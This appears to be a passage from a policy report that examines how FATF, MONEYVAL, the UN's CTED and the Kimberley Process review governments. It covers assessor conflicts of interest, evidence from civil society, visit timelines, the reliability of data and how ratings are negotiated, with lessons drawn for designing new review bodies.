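The president's role in confirming assessors can also create a conflict of interest. Giles Thomson of the UK became FATF's president in July 2026, and assessors are due to visit the UK in June 2027. On the normal timetable, he would confirm the team assessing the UK by about November 2026. The Secretariat does much of the selection, so this need not lead to favouritism. But any body whose chair comes from a member government should have someone else confirm the assessors when that government is reviewed.

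Since the assessors' own countries will be reviewed too, MONEYVAL bars two countries under evaluation at the same time from supplying assessors to each other. This prevents them from directly trading lenient reviews, but an official may still go easy on a country that could send an assessor to theirs three years later. An official whose own country received a harsh report may instead see no reason to be lenient with others. Mixed teams make either bias less likely to decide a rating, because the official would have to persuade four or five colleagues from other governments.

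MONEYVAL evidently worries about lobbying as well. Its rules forbid officials of the assessed country from approaching assessors outside the formal process or pressuring them through their superiors at home. Any contact must go through the Secretariat or take place in its presence. FATF also tells the country who is on the team and which subjects each assessor will lead on, so a government that wanted to lobby the assessors would know whom to approach.

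It is hard to say how often this happens, because published research covers how reviews affect countries much more than the pressures on the people who carry them out. Former assessors could provide some of the missing evidence, but they signed confidentiality agreements that cover the team's internal discussions. A new review body could collect better evidence by questioning its assessors in confidence after every review and publishing how many had been approached.

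### Firms and charities in FATF evaluations

FATF assessors need to hear from people outside government because officials are unreliable sources on their own failures. During the visit, assessors meet a sample of banks and other firms, including casinos, estate agents, lawyers and accountants. They should generally be able to meet these firms privately if the presence of officials might inhibit discussion, since a bank's compliance officer, for example, is unlikely to complain in front of the regulator that it never reads her reports.

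The government drafts the programme, so it has the first chance to suggest which firms the assessors meet, though the assessors can ask for others. FATF's list of people to meet covers banks and businesses in detail but mentions academics and civil society only at the end, among other bodies that "may be relevant".

Charities have a particular reason to want to speak to assessors. One of FATF's Recommendations concerns terrorists' abuse of non-profit organisations, and some governments have used it against critics. The International Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ICNL) says that numerous countries since 2014 have cited the rules on money laundering and terrorist financing to justify restrictions on civil society. A government could present a law that burdens every charity with paperwork as proof of its compliance, and assessors who spoke only to officials might count the law in its favour.

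For a long time charities had no regular way to give FATF's assessors their own account. The Charity & Security Network's *U.S. Nonprofit Organizations and the FATF Mutual Evaluation Process 2015-16* (2017) records one American group's attempt to contribute to the US evaluation. In the Global NPO Coalition on FATF's *NPO Coalition submission on FATF Strategic Review 2020* (2020), non-profits complained that nobody knew what they could submit or when, and warned that assessors might rely too heavily on governments. Philea's *Foundations and wider NPO sector can input more easily into FATF evaluation* (2021) reported that FATF now let non-profits send evidence directly to assessors and suggest which organisations the assessors should meet.

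A serious limitation of this channel is that FATF passes every submission to the assessed country and identifies its source, as the Global NPO Coalition on FATF's *NPO input into the Mutual Evaluation process* warns. This is fair in Canada, since the government should be able to answer its critics, but in a country that jails activists it will discourage the people whose evidence matters most. Private meetings during the visit help only if the assessors already know whom to ask for.

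In 2025, FATF added another procedure for cases in which a country misapplies the standards and disrupts legitimate charities. According to MONEYVAL's *Mitigating the unintended consequences of the FATF Standards*, countries, the IMF and the World Bank can use it to raise concerns. A charity that has lost its bank account would therefore benefit from finding a government or one of these institutions willing to raise its case.

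The UK has gone further than other countries. In June 2026 the FATF Secretariat held a training session at the Treasury in London on how researchers and other non-government groups could submit evidence for the UK's evaluation. The session was the first of its kind, according to *Opening the Door*, a commentary from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London think tank. RUSI has set up a group of outside experts to submit evidence, so it has a stake in the experiment. It acknowledges the argument that closed proceedings allow candid assessments, but sees no evidence that secrecy has helped FATF do its job.

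RUSI is right that outsiders can offer evidence that governments and banks lack, particularly on how criminals respond to the rules. But RUSI is a well-known institute based near the Treasury, which gives it advantages that a small charity under a hostile government lacks. The British evaluation will show whether independent evidence can change a rating, but not whether FATF can obtain such evidence where the government would prefer to suppress it.

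### Observers without a vote

CTED's teams do not include members from industry or civil society, as Kimberley teams do. The Security Council has encouraged CTED to consult civil society, academics and business, and CTED has run a network of researchers since 2015. Its staff can ask to meet local groups during a visit, but they visit with the government's consent, and the groups have no part in writing the assessment.

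Industry and civil society have a stronger position in the Kimberley Process, though a limited one. The scheme's founding document calls them observers and invites them to plenary meetings. They also sit on working groups, but only governments make decisions, which they do by consensus. Governments can therefore decline to act on a damning report that observers helped to write.

Two of the organisations that did most to create the scheme eventually left. Global Witness, a British group whose investigations in the 1990s exposed how diamonds paid for Angola's civil war, withdrew in December 2011. It said the Process had failed to deal with Côte d'Ivoire, Venezuela and Zimbabwe. The governments in the Process had just agreed to let Zimbabwe export diamonds from the disputed Marange fields. Global Witness also objected that the definition of conflict diamonds covered those that financed rebel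 groups but not those linked to violence by governments.

IMPACT, a Canadian organisation formerly called Partnership Africa Canada, left in December 2017. It argued that the controls inside many countries were too weak to show where a diamond came from, that governments would not reform them, and that the certificates therefore gave buyers false confidence.

Defenders of the scheme replied that it had greatly reduced the trade in rebel diamonds and that critics could achieve more from inside. Benson, writing for the industry after both departures, says that closed-door discussions are frank and that in most difficult cases review teams' recommendations led to programmes that improved matters. But outsiders cannot easily check this, because the Process rarely publishes the teams' recommendations.

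Other civil society groups, many of them from African mining countries, decided to stay. They had boycotted the Process throughout 2016 to protest the United Arab Emirates' chairmanship, and returned in 2017. Their choice to stay is understandable, because a group that leaves loses its places on review teams and its access to the reports. But a boycott or resignation is a drastic way to object to a single finding or decision. A review body that wants its critics to stay could let any team member attach a written dissent to the report.

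## From state reports to on-site assessment in the UN counter-terrorism system

For its first three years, the Counter-Terrorism Committee depended mainly on what governments wrote about themselves. Resolution 1373, which the Security Council adopted on 28 September 2001, called on every state to report within 90 days on what it had done to comply. The committee read each report and sent back questions for the state to answer in another report. According to CTED's *Assessments*, many experts consider these reports the world's largest body of information on states' capacity to counter terrorism.

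Writing the reports took a lot of work, and UN diplomats began to complain of "reporting fatigue". In a small foreign ministry, the same few officials might be answering this committee as well as the Council's committees on al-Qaida and on weapons proliferation. The committee, based in New York, also had little means of checking the answers. A government could send it a border control law, but the text would not show whether officers at a remote crossing could look up a wanted person.

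In March 2004 the Council created CTED through resolution 1535 and recognised that the committee needed to visit states to do its job. The first visits took place in 2005. States still report to the committee, but it publishes only the reports from 2001 to 2006.

By September 2009 CTED had visited more than 40 states. It had also compiled a preliminary implementation assessment, a desk record of how far a state had carried out resolution 1373, for each of the 192 states then in the UN. The Counter-Terrorism Committee's *Survey of the implementation of Security Council resolution 1373 (2001)* (2009) drew on both, and suggests that visits added information the desk records lacked. For example, every state in North Africa had adopted the international code on port security, but CTED's experts saw gaps in practice at ports in the states they visited. In southern Africa, where they had visited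 only one of ten states, two governments had not supplied information on whether sheltering terrorists was a crime.

CTED later replaced the preliminary assessment with the detailed implementation survey, and in January 2021 it launched a password-protected portal for an electronic version. The portal keeps the core of the older surveys so that experts can see how a country has changed over time. Lana Nusseibeh, the United Arab Emirates ambassador who chaired the committee in 2023, told the Council that the electronic survey would make desk reviews more consistent and supply figures for its decisions.

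Even in a better database, information goes out of date. CTED surveyed Hungary in 2019 and Hungary replied in 2020, but the experts did not visit until June 2025. The first item on their agenda was a presentation by Hungarian officials, partly on what had changed in the meantime.

### A country visit from selection to follow-up

The current rules for visits date from July 2020. Every year the committee decides which states to visit. CTED then asks each government for its consent through its mission to the UN, and invites other organisations to send experts. In *Continuity Amid Change*, Bonnefont, Sarfati and Ipe (2021) found the choice of countries "not entirely transparent" and suggested basing it more explicitly on risk. Their study drew on interviews, a survey and workshops with committee members, UN officials and civil society.

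The visit to Hungary is the easiest to follow because the government later published the report, with some passages removed. The Counter-Terrorism Committee lists a team of 11. Natalia Gherman, CTED's executive director, brought six colleagues, and the UN Office of Counter-Terrorism, the UN Office on Drugs and Crime, the World Customs Organization and Europol (the EU's police agency) each sent one expert.

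On Monday 16 June, the team split into two groups after an overview from the hosts. One questioned officials about terrorism law and the courts, and the other discussed extremism, including in prisons. On Tuesday, one group was scheduled to work on terrorist financing. A second was to discuss policing and borders and then inspect Budapest airport for three hours, and a third was to meet civil society groups and the national human rights commissioner. On Wednesday, some of the experts inspected the Röszke crossing on the Serbian border while the others prepared the preliminary findings, which the team presented to the hosts that afternoon.

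This is very fast. The agenda left one hour between the end of the border inspection and the presentation, so what the experts saw at Röszke can hardly have affected the presentation much. The next day one of the team, Ahmed Seif El-Dawla, was leading a follow-up visit to Norway. In two days there, his delegation met officials from more than two dozen public bodies and inspected Oslo's airport and port, according to CTED's *Counter-Terrorism Committee conducts follow-up assessment visit to Norway* (2025). FATF assessors have several times as long for a narrower subject. CTED's experts must therefore rely much more on documents and on what the government sends them afterwards.

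Once the team has gone home, the rules set these deadlines:

| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
| Two weeks after the visit | Team sends preliminary findings to the committee, which hears them with the visited state present |
| 45 days after the visit | CTED sends the state a full draft |
| 30 days later | State returns its comments |
| 15 days later | CTED considers the comments and submits the report; the committee can amend it before adoption |
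| 30 days after the state is asked | State identifies anything it wants kept confidential |
| Nine months after the final report | State describes what it has done about the recommendations |
| Within 15 months | Committee may ask the state for an oral briefing |

If everyone keeps to this timetable, the committee receives the report three months after the visit. The committee can amend the text, so its 15 member governments have final control over the report of the UN experts' findings.

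### Long waits between visits

CTED had made more than 182 visits to over 112 states by September 2022, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*. The totals had reached 200 visits and 117 states by November 2023, and more than 220 visits and 122 states by June 2026. About 70 of the UN's 193 members had still not received a visit after two decades.

The pandemic accounts for part of the shortfall. In February 2020 the committee approved visits to 33 states. CTED's *Conducting hybrid assessment visits to some Member States pro tempore* (2021) records that its experts reached Equatorial Guinea and Qatar before travel stopped. CTED resumed on-site visits in April 2022, when a team went to Bulgaria. In between, it held parts of some visits online. The official totals include 11 of these online parts, so they slightly overstate how often experts travelled.

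The pace is slow even in normal years. Nusseibeh reported eight visits for 2023, with six weeks of the year left. At eight a year, CTED would need 24 years to visit every UN member once, whereas FATF now aims to evaluate each country every six years.

CTED first visited Italy in 2015 and returned in March 2026, and it visited Jamaica in 2017 and again in June 2026, according to its *Assessment Visit*. Austria and Hungary had their first visits only in 2025. CTED visited North Macedonia in 2006 and 2011, and its *News Articles* reports the next visit 15 years later, in November 2026. After gaps this long, officials may not know about the earlier recommendations.

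### Recommendations without public ratings

Hungary received 72 recommendations and no grades, with the more urgent recommendations marked as priorities. The strongest criticism was of its criminal code, which defines terrorist intent partly as intent to "change or interfere with" another state's social or economic order. The committee warned that this wording could cover protest or civil disobedience, and asked Hungary to limit the offence to violent acts. Other recommendations were practical, such as giving officers at the airport and border crossings access to INTERPOL's network, which only Hungary's national INTERPOL bureau had.

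CTED has compared states publicly only by region. Between 2005 and 2021 it produced global surveys that counted how many states in a region had taken a required step fully, partly or not at all. Its experts had to judge each state to produce these totals, but they did not publish the individual judgements. Readers could sometimes identify a state anyway. In the 2009 survey, the committee wrote that "the visited State" was the only one in southern Africa to have prosecuted a case successfully under its counter-terrorism laws, so anyone who knew which countries CTED had visited could name it. The Council ended the surveys in 2021, and after that even the regional totals were no longer available to outsiders.

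The need for consent probably explains most of the reluctance to grade. A government that feared being publicly rated "non-compliant" could decline the visit, and CTED, unlike FATF, has no power to refer a country for public listing if it does. Fair grading would also need an agreed standard. Resolution 1373 requires states to make terrorist acts serious crimes but does not define terrorism, so two governments whose laws cover very different conduct can both claim to comply. And a grade is little help to a donor deciding whether to pay for passport scanners, who needs to know which border posts lack them.

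Bonnefont and colleagues nevertheless suggested adding a rating system or a "whitelist" to the electronic survey to encourage compliance. Governments might accept a list of good performers more readily than a full set of ratings, although the list would still show which states had been left off. CTED still does not publish ratings or a whitelist.

### Are the visits useful?

Naureen Chowdhury Fink, who worked at CTED and later represented Britain on the committee, argues in *CTED's Mandate Renewal* (Global Observatory) that the visits give a unique picture of terrorist threats and what governments do about them. She adds that preparing answers for CTED often makes ministries talk to one another. Most of the people Bonnefont and colleagues consulted also valued the technical quality of the assessments.

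The Hungarian report partly supports this. Its analysis of the criminal code is specific enough for a legislator to use. But recommendations 62 and 66 are nearly identical requests for safeguards for charities that help refugees. Another recommendation mentions Hungary's "Customs Committee", although the country's customs service is the National Tax and Customs Administration. The phrase may have been copied from a report on another country. Some borrowing is understandable in a report with 72 recommendations, but a government that wanted to dismiss the findings could use it as a reason.

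The team that visited Hungary included an expert from the UN Office on Drugs and Crime, which stood to gain from the findings. Help from that office is the first item in the report's list of possible assistance. The advice may be sound, since the office has expertise in organised crime.

The findings also have to reach the donors who pay for assistance. CTED has shared 52 visit reports on a UN platform for agencies that work on counter-terrorism, but it has made more than four times as many visits. Fink writes that CTED sometimes finalises reports long after the visit, "if ever". If a report on a border post arrives two years after the visit, a donor may already have bought the wrong equipment.

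Consent helps CTED obtain candid information from officials, but it also limits who else its experts can hear from. Bonnefont and colleagues found that teams often met no civil society groups, or only groups that people the researchers consulted called "government friendly". CTED held separate meetings with civil society in Hungary and Norway in 2025, so the practice may have improved, at least in Europe, though an announcement that a meeting took place does not show who chose the participants.

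### Human rights and weak follow-up

Resolution 1373 mentioned human rights only in connection with refugees. The committee adopted human rights guidance for CTED in 2006, and the experts now raise the subject on every visit. They told Hungary, for example, that its offence of assisting "illegal migration" was too broad, even though the authorities had examined only three cases and prosecuted none.

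Critics think this correction is far too small. The Global Center, the research group that published Bonnefont and colleagues' study, also examined the whole UN counter-terrorism system in *Beyond Incremental Reform*. The report counts 232 communications from UN human rights experts between June 2023 and June 2025 about abuses linked to counter-terrorism. That figure measures what governments did, and many of them would have jailed their opponents without any UN resolution. But the Council did not define terrorism when it told every state to pass laws against it, and CTED has been asking states to narrow those laws ever since. Designers of other standards should define the prohibited conduct before they check whether states have banned it.

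The system is weakest after the committee adopts a report. States are supposed to explain within nine months what they have done, but Fink says it remains unclear how far they act on the recommendations. Some, including Switzerland and the Philippines, have reported back voluntarily, but they can choose which recommendations to mention. In 2021 the Council asked CTED to review the effectiveness, timeliness and impact of its visits. Fink wrote that four years later neither the public nor the wider UN membership had seen the result.

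Bonnefont and colleagues found no objective data showing that CTED's work has improved compliance, though many people assume it has. CTED could track its recommendations better without requiring states to give up confidentiality, by recording the status of each one on its portal and publishing only the share that states had completed. The database of recommendations it has been working on with the UN Office of Counter-Terrorism would be the obvious place to start.

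### The 2025 renewal and the visits of 2026

The Council could have addressed these problems when CTED's mandate came up for renewal in December 2025. The *December 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) from Security Council Report, an independent group that follows the Council, said that at least one permanent member might seek to change the language on human rights and gender. Members apparently agreed from the outset to leave CTED's tasks unchanged, which protected that language but also ruled out any new duty to track recommendations.

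Council members disagreed only about how long the mandate should last. According to Security Council Report's *Counter-Terrorism* (2025), the United States, which drafted the text, wanted the mandate to end in March 2028. The other 14 members wanted the usual four years, and 13 of them formally objected to that date. On 29 December the Council unanimously adopted resolution 2810, which extends the mandate to 5 January 2029.

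The next day, the UN's budget committee finished its work on the 2026 budget. *UN's USD 3.45 Billion Budget for 2026 Reflects Deep Cuts*, published by the Canadian think tank IISD, reports that governments argued over staff reductions and money for special political missions, the category that includes CTED. It is unclear how much of the cut fell on CTED's staff. Its teams kept travelling in 2026, visiting Lebanon, Bosnia and Herzegovina, and North Macedonia between mid-October and early November.

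CTED limited the Lebanese visit to criminal justice and law enforcement, and says it often covers the remaining subjects on later trips. Narrower visits let a small team look more closely at each subject. But if Lebanon waits as long as Italy did for its next visit, its border controls and rules on terrorist financing could go without an on-site check until the late 2030s.

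## Testing what governments say about themselves

A government under review knows far more about its own performance than the reviewers do. Its ministries hold the laws, case files and statistics, and its officials choose what to send. CTED's desk surveys depend heavily on what governments send, and a review of AI safety rules would also need records that only companies hold. Reviewers can make the government prove its case, and they can also look for evidence it does not control.

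### The burden of proof

FATF requires the country to show that it complies with the standards and that its system works. For example, if the government cannot show that its prosecutors pursue corruption cases, the assessor has no basis for a good rating and does not have to prove that prosecutors neglect such cases.

Assessors may ask for any relevant documents, data or other information, though the country can redact documents where necessary. Under FATF's procedures, the government describes its risks and any changes to its laws seven months before the assessors visit. About three months later, it explains how well it achieves each of the 11 outcomes, with figures and examples. The assessors reply two months before the visit with their first findings and a list of what is missing, and the country then has only two or three weeks to answer. When the assessors later send the country a draft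 report, they should explain which evidence they left out and why.

If a government sends material late, FATF's president can write to the responsible minister, and FATF can postpone the report and publicise the delay. If postponement is not feasible, the assessors finish the report with the information they have. The prospect of this probably deters lateness more than postponement does, because a government expecting a bad report might welcome a delay. If a country is already under review by the International Co-operation Review Group, FATF allows postponement only in extraordinary circumstances and can state publicly that the country is not cooperating.

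Putting the burden of proof on the country works better against missing evidence than against selective evidence, because a government with 100 investigations can present only the three that went well. The rule can also penalise a country whose police do good work but keep poor records.

### What assessors did with the figures

In 2017 Michael Levi, Peter Reuter and Terence Halliday, academics who study crime and regulation, examined how FATF's evaluations used data. They looked at reports from the round of 2004 to 2012, focusing on Germany, the Netherlands and Mauritius, where they also interviewed officials. They then read the national risk assessments that Canada, Japan, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States prepared for the following round.

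The older reports included a section on crime in the country. In the Mauritius report, this section took up less than a page. The IMF wrote 11 pages in its evaluation of Germany and nine in its evaluation of the Netherlands, but it chose its figures oddly. The Dutch report had a paragraph and a graph on the cannabis nurseries that police had dismantled, although cannabis growing produced only about a fortieth of the country's estimated criminal proceeds. The German and Dutch reports used different crime indicators and did not explain why. Levi, Reuter and Halliday concluded that the assessors had used whatever broadly relevant figures they could get. The assessors could get very little on terrorist financing because governments classify so much of the material.

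The assessors also compared figures that measured different things. Germany expected banks to check a suspicion before reporting it, while Britain expected them to report any concern. German banks filed about 7,000 reports of suspicious transactions a year and British banks about 210,000, which made Germany look lax. Nobody had shown which approach caught more launderers.

German filings rose from 7,349 in 2008 to 24,054 in 2014. Levi, Reuter and Halliday thought the critical evaluation of 2010 was a reasonable explanation, though they could not prove it. Bankers said in interviews that Germany's financial intelligence unit, which receives the reports, later complained that their quality was declining. If the evaluation did cause the increase, it improved Germany's filing statistics but made the reports less useful.

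The five risk assessments were expected to be better than average because they came from countries with strong reputations in financial regulation. The American and Singaporean documents mostly described ways of laundering money and illustrated each with a case. The American one also called the country's controls "generally successful" in minimising risk without explaining the basis for that judgement, at a time when US authorities were heavily fining major banks for breaking the rules. Japan supplied many tables of enforcement figures, but treated the cases its authorities had caught as representative of all laundering. Britain and Canada did better because both gathered expert judgements methodically and used them to compare risks across sectors.

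FATF's evaluators were easier to satisfy. They praised Singapore's assessment, commenting mainly on how the government had prepared it, and repeated Canada's estimate of its criminal proceeds without questioning it. But they told Norway that its assessment was of limited value.

### Why the amount of money laundered cannot measure success

Nobody knows how much money criminals launder, so a system against money laundering can't be put to the obvious test of whether the amount falls. In 1996 the IMF estimated the worldwide total at $590 billion to $1.5 trillion, a range that Levi, Reuter and Halliday say rested on very modest evidence. FATF spent four years trying to produce a properly documented estimate and failed. It could not settle what counted as laundering or which data to trust.

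A narrow definition of money laundering covers only active attempts to hide where money came from, while a broad one covers everything criminals do with their takings, including buying groceries. Estimates of the underlying crimes are also unstable. American researchers estimated spending on marijuana at $10.5 billion for 2000. Ten years later, the same team used essentially the same data with new assumptions and estimated $25 billion for 2001. An error that large would hide any plausible effect of better enforcement.

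Even an accurate total would be hard to interpret. It could rise simply because governments had added tax evasion to the list of crimes whose proceeds count. The rules are meant to reduce the crimes that produce the money, but those crimes may rise or fall for reasons unrelated to banks.

FATF's effectiveness ratings therefore show whether authorities investigate, convict and confiscate in proportion to the risks, but not whether the country has less crime as a result. Knowing what authorities do is still useful, and the three authors accept faster information-sharing and more confiscation as reasonable intermediate goals. But whoever designs a new review should decide and state whether it will measure what authorities do or what effect it has.

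### What FATF has changed since

Levi, Reuter and Halliday complained that Brazil would go 11 years between evaluations, a period in which a huge corruption investigation implicated its last three presidents. The six-year cycle should shorten such waits, and FATF now gives priority to countries with outdated evaluations, high risks or large financial sectors.

Assessors also test the government's account of its risks before the visit. They start with it, compare it with credible outside sources and decide which areas need most attention during the visit. They list those sources in an annex to the report, so readers can see whether the assessors relied on anyone besides officials.

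These changes do not supply the missing data. Ferwerda and Reuter (2022), in *National Assessments of Money Laundering Risks*, studied the published assessments of eight systemically important countries and found that each defined and analysed risk very differently, and that every approach had serious problems. Nershi (2021), in *Testing Money Laundering's Economic Costs*, suggests that the lack of reliable data has made it hard for FATF to identify countries that fail to enforce the rules.

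### Counting diamonds

Governments' claims are easier to check under the Kimberley Process because people can weigh diamonds. Participants agree to supply complete statistics so that others can reconcile production with trade, as Global Witness' *Major Diamond Player in Non-Compliance with Worldwide Agreement* explains.

The first comparison is between trading partners. If Angola reports sending 100,000 carats to the United Arab Emirates, the Emirates should report receiving about 100,000 carats from Angola. The second is within one country, which should not export more than it mined, imported and already held in stock. Any excess must have come from a source missing from the records. Prices are a further clue, since a parcel that multiplies in value between two customs offices was probably misdeclared at one of them.

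The Republic of Congo failed the second test. It produces few diamonds and lies across the river from the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which mines them on a large scale. According to Global Witness' *Kimberley Process Gets Some Teeth*, the Republic of Congo joined the scheme in 2003 because it had passed the required regulations, and nobody assessed whether it enforced them.

Africa Confidential's *Caught out* (2004) put the Republic of Congo's diamond production at about 50,000 carats a year. The country was exporting 5.2 million, according to Balint-Kurti's Associated Press report *Congo Suspended From World* (2004), and had reported no imports. On those figures, about 99 per cent of the diamonds it exported had no recorded origin.

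The Process sent a review mission, with the government's consent, from 31 May to 4 June 2004. The team saw no sign of diamond production, according to the Canadian Mining Journal's *Republic of Congo Dropped from 'Clean' Diamond List*. The team's confidential report, quoted in the Sun Journal, concluded that almost all the exported stones had entered the country "without any official documentation whatsoever". Congo had also declared gem-quality stones in Switzerland at an average of 98 cents a carat, when the average market price was $75.90. The investigators suspected that officials wanted to evade taxes and hide revenue. The government insisted that all its exports came from its own mines.

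On 9 July, five weeks after the team left, the chair of the Process removed Congo from the list of participants. The European Commission then removed Congo from the list in EU law. Diamond World's *Republic of Congo readmitted into KP* reports that the country returned in November 2007, after convincing experts that it had tightened its controls.

Congo found the statistics hard to dispute because it had reported the exports itself. But the statistics left open an innocent explanation, that the country had large mines missing from its production figures, and the reviewers had to visit to rule it out.

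Fraud is usually harder to detect than this. A country that really mines 500,000 carats a year could add 50,000 smuggled ones, and the increase might look like the result of a good season. Partnership Africa Canada's *Killing Kimberley*, on the state of the scheme in late 2006, describes massive fraud in Brazil and systematic smuggling in Guyana, both of which the organisation had uncovered itself. It also cites a UN report that Ghana had certified conflict diamonds from Côte d'Ivoire. All three countries mined diamonds of their own, so illicit stones could pass unnoticed among them.

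The check also fails if officials invent production figures to match the exports, which is easy where most of the mining is informal. Figures reported honestly can also disagree, because a shipment leaves in December and arrives in January, or because two valuers disagree about its worth. A participant may also supply no figures at all. In November 2006 the plenary agreed to publish the names of participants that habitually failed to supply them.

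Outsiders can make the same comparisons if they have the data. The campaign group Global Witness used the UN's public trade statistics in *Loopholes in the Kimberley Process* to identify millions of dollars' worth of illegal and suspicious trading. In July 2005 the group reported that Lebanese customs had recorded rough diamond imports worth $156 million from the Republic of Congo (Global Witness, 2005). The trade was legal because Lebanon, like the Republic of Congo, was outside the scheme, but it raised doubts about Lebanon's application to rejoin.

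### Other ways to check a government's account

Assessors cannot weigh laundered money as they can a shipment of diamonds, but other governments see part of the reviewed state's work. Seven months before a visit, FATF invites its members to describe their experience of cooperating with the country. The assessors also pick out the governments likely to know most, such as a neighbour whose customs officers work on the same border. The responses can reveal that a country ignores requests for bank records, which its own officials are unlikely to volunteer, but they reveal little about purely domestic failures. Because FATF shows the responses to the reviewed country, as it does with submissions from charities, a partner that still needs the country's help may soften its criticism.

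Private interviews can uncover disagreements within the government. FATF assessors may ask to meet one agency without the others, and a police investigator might then say that prosecutors keep dropping her cases. But interviews miss whatever the witness does not know or is afraid to say, and in a small agency the minister may easily guess who complained. Assessors should therefore use an interview as a reason to request records, and not base a finding on one person's word.

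Case files provide better evidence if reviewers choose them. FATF asks countries for examples, and governments naturally send successes. A reviewer could instead ask for a numbered list of all cases closed in the past year and pick 20 at random. If one case in ten had a serious fault, the sample would have an 88 per cent chance of containing at least one. Sampling would expose investigations the authorities had abandoned without good reason, but not crimes they had never investigated. Reviewers would also need time, translators and legal permission to read the files, and a government could still omit embarrassing cases from the list.

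Court judgments, company registers, press investigations and leaks can contradict an official account without the government's help. The Panama Papers, a leak of documents from a Panamanian law firm, showed that banks and law firms around the world had routinely broken the rules. But these sources provide the most information where journalists are free and courts publish their decisions, so a reviewer who relied on them too heavily would find more fault with open countries than with secretive ones.

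Covert testing shows how firms behave when they do not know anyone is checking. Researchers have posed as suspicious customers, and the firms they approached followed the rules in only 30 per cent of cases in the United States and 52 per cent in the United Kingdom, according to figures cited by Nershi. The method is much less useful for assessing police or prosecutors, because researchers cannot stage a serious crime to see whether anyone investigates it. Reviewers who visit with a government's consent could hardly pose as criminals without its knowledge, but they could ask it to approve a period of testing in advance without telling it which firms they would approach or when.

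## How findings are negotiated and adopted

FATF allows at least 29 weeks between the end of a visit and the Plenary that discusses the report. At the visit's closing meeting, the assessors give officials a written summary of their main findings. Over the following months, the government can comment on two drafts and argue with the assessors in person.

A country cannot raise its ratings by reforming quickly after the assessors' visit. Assessors count only laws in force and results the authorities have achieved by the end of the visit. If parliament passes a missing law a month later, the country has to wait for the follow-up process to get credit for it. The negotiation is therefore about whether the assessors understood the evidence and how harshly they judged it.

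### Seven months of drafting

| Weeks before the Plenary | Step |
|---|---|
| 29 to 24 | Assessors write the first draft |
| 24 to 20 | Country comments |
| 20 to 16 | Assessors write the second draft |
| 16 to 13 | Country and outside reviewers comment |
| 13 to 9 | Assessors and country work through the comments |
| 9 | Face-to-face meeting, usually a day and a half |
| 9 to 6 | Assessors finish the draft and its summary |
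| 6 to 4 | All delegations comment |
| 4 to 2 | Working group's co-chairs choose the key issues |
| 2 to 0 | Delegations prepare, and the working group meets |

These intervals come from FATF's October 2024 procedures, which have since been amended. MONEYVAL's *Revised Rules of procedure For the 6th round of mutual evaluations* (May 2026) also set a minimum of 29 weeks, with nearly identical steps.

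The first draft contains proposed ratings and a list of key recommended actions. With few exceptions, FATF sets these actions only for outcomes rated moderate or low, and normally no more than two or three for each. A government that gets an outcome raised from moderate to substantial therefore avoids most or all of the deadlines that would have come with the lower rating. This gives even a country in no danger of public listing a good reason to contest a single step on the scale.

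The assessors should say in the notes accompanying both drafts which views they are unwilling to change, and why. The outside reviewers receive the second draft together with the country's comments on the first, so they can ask whether the assessors changed their views because of new evidence or because the government complained.

Only a few disputes should remain by the time of the face-to-face meeting. One or both co-chairs of FATF's working group on evaluations normally attend, since they will later choose the issues for debate. Major changes after this meeting can trigger another check by the outside reviewers, which makes it harder for a government to win a late concession without outside review.

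### Choosing what to debate

The main report can run to 100 pages, with a technical annex of up to 60 more, but the Plenary spends three to four hours on it. The co-chairs therefore prepare a list of key issues, usually five and never more than seven. They consult the country and the assessors, read the delegations' written comments and consider what each side most wants to discuss. Secretariat staff who helped prepare the report should stay out of the selection where possible.

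The working group first debates the list of issues. If it settles an issue by consensus, the Plenary receives the result for information only. In the Plenary, the assessors present their main findings and the country makes a short statement. Members then discuss the unresolved issues and the key recommended actions.

There are 51 ratings and at most seven issues for discussion, so most ratings are never debated. The selection probably also favours upgrades, because a government has good reason to nominate the ratings it wants raised, while few delegations will risk losing goodwill by trying to lower another country's. MONEYVAL partly remedies this by letting its co-chairs add an issue that no delegation has raised, particularly if they have concerns about a rating.

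The UK's evaluation will also test how FATF handles a conflict of interest. The Plenary could discuss the report in February 2028, when Giles Thomson will still be FATF's president, because the UK presidency runs until the end of that June. The co-chairs consult the president before they finalise the list of key issues, so they would be asking a British official which criticisms of Britain to discuss. MONEYVAL's chair must hand over to someone else while members discuss and adopt a report on the chair's own country. Any review body should have that rule and apply it to the choice of issues as well.

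### What counts as consensus

The assessors' draft findings and ratings stand unless FATF's members agree by consensus to change them, and the assessed country has no vote. The finished report belongs to FATF, not the assessors, and the Plenary has the final say on its wording. If members agree that part of a report is wrong but cannot correct it immediately, they can adopt the report subject to amendment, or postpone it to the next Plenary if the changes are large.

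FATF's description of the rule does not specify how many objectors it takes to prevent a consensus, so one delegation may not be able to block a change. MONEYVAL's rules are clearer in that they do not require unanimity for a consensus. The chair decides whether members have reached a consensus by considering how many delegations spoke on each side, what they said, how well they supported it, past practice and the assessors' views. Without a consensus, the draft stays as it is, and members who disagree can have their dissent recorded in the report of the meeting.

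A Council of Europe record of a MONEYVAL debate shows how hard that judgement can be. Delegations disagreed over a country's rating for Immediate Outcome 6, which covers the use of financial intelligence. The country was presumably Estonia, since the record refers to its intelligence unit as the EFIU. Fifteen delegations wanted to raise the rating from moderate to substantial. They argued that the unit's work met investigators' needs and that the most important sectors, such as banks, were reporting suspicious transactions. The United States, an observer, agreed.

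Only the UK backed the assessors. It argued that two weaknesses they had found required major improvements, which is how FATF's methodology defines a moderate rating. If consensus meant unanimity, that objection alone would have kept the rating unchanged. Under MONEYVAL's present rules, a chair would have to decide whether one delegation's objection, supported by the definition, outweighed the views of 15 others.

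All of those 15 except Germany undergo MONEYVAL evaluations themselves. They may have found the evidence convincing, but each also stood to gain from a generous reading of the scale.

### How often do ratings change?

No one seems to have published a count of how often plenaries raise or lower ratings. FATF does not publish its drafts, so outsiders usually have nothing to compare with the final report. MONEYVAL's meeting records could support a count for one region, although some entries are too vague. For example, MONEYVAL adopted its report on Serbia in December 2025 "as amended during the Working Groups and the Plenary", according to the Council of Europe. Those amendments could be anything from a corrected date to a higher rating.

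Given the incentives, plenaries probably raise ratings more often than they lower them. But no one has compiled the figures, so it is unclear whether they raise one rating in 50 or one in five.

### Documented lobbying and general claims

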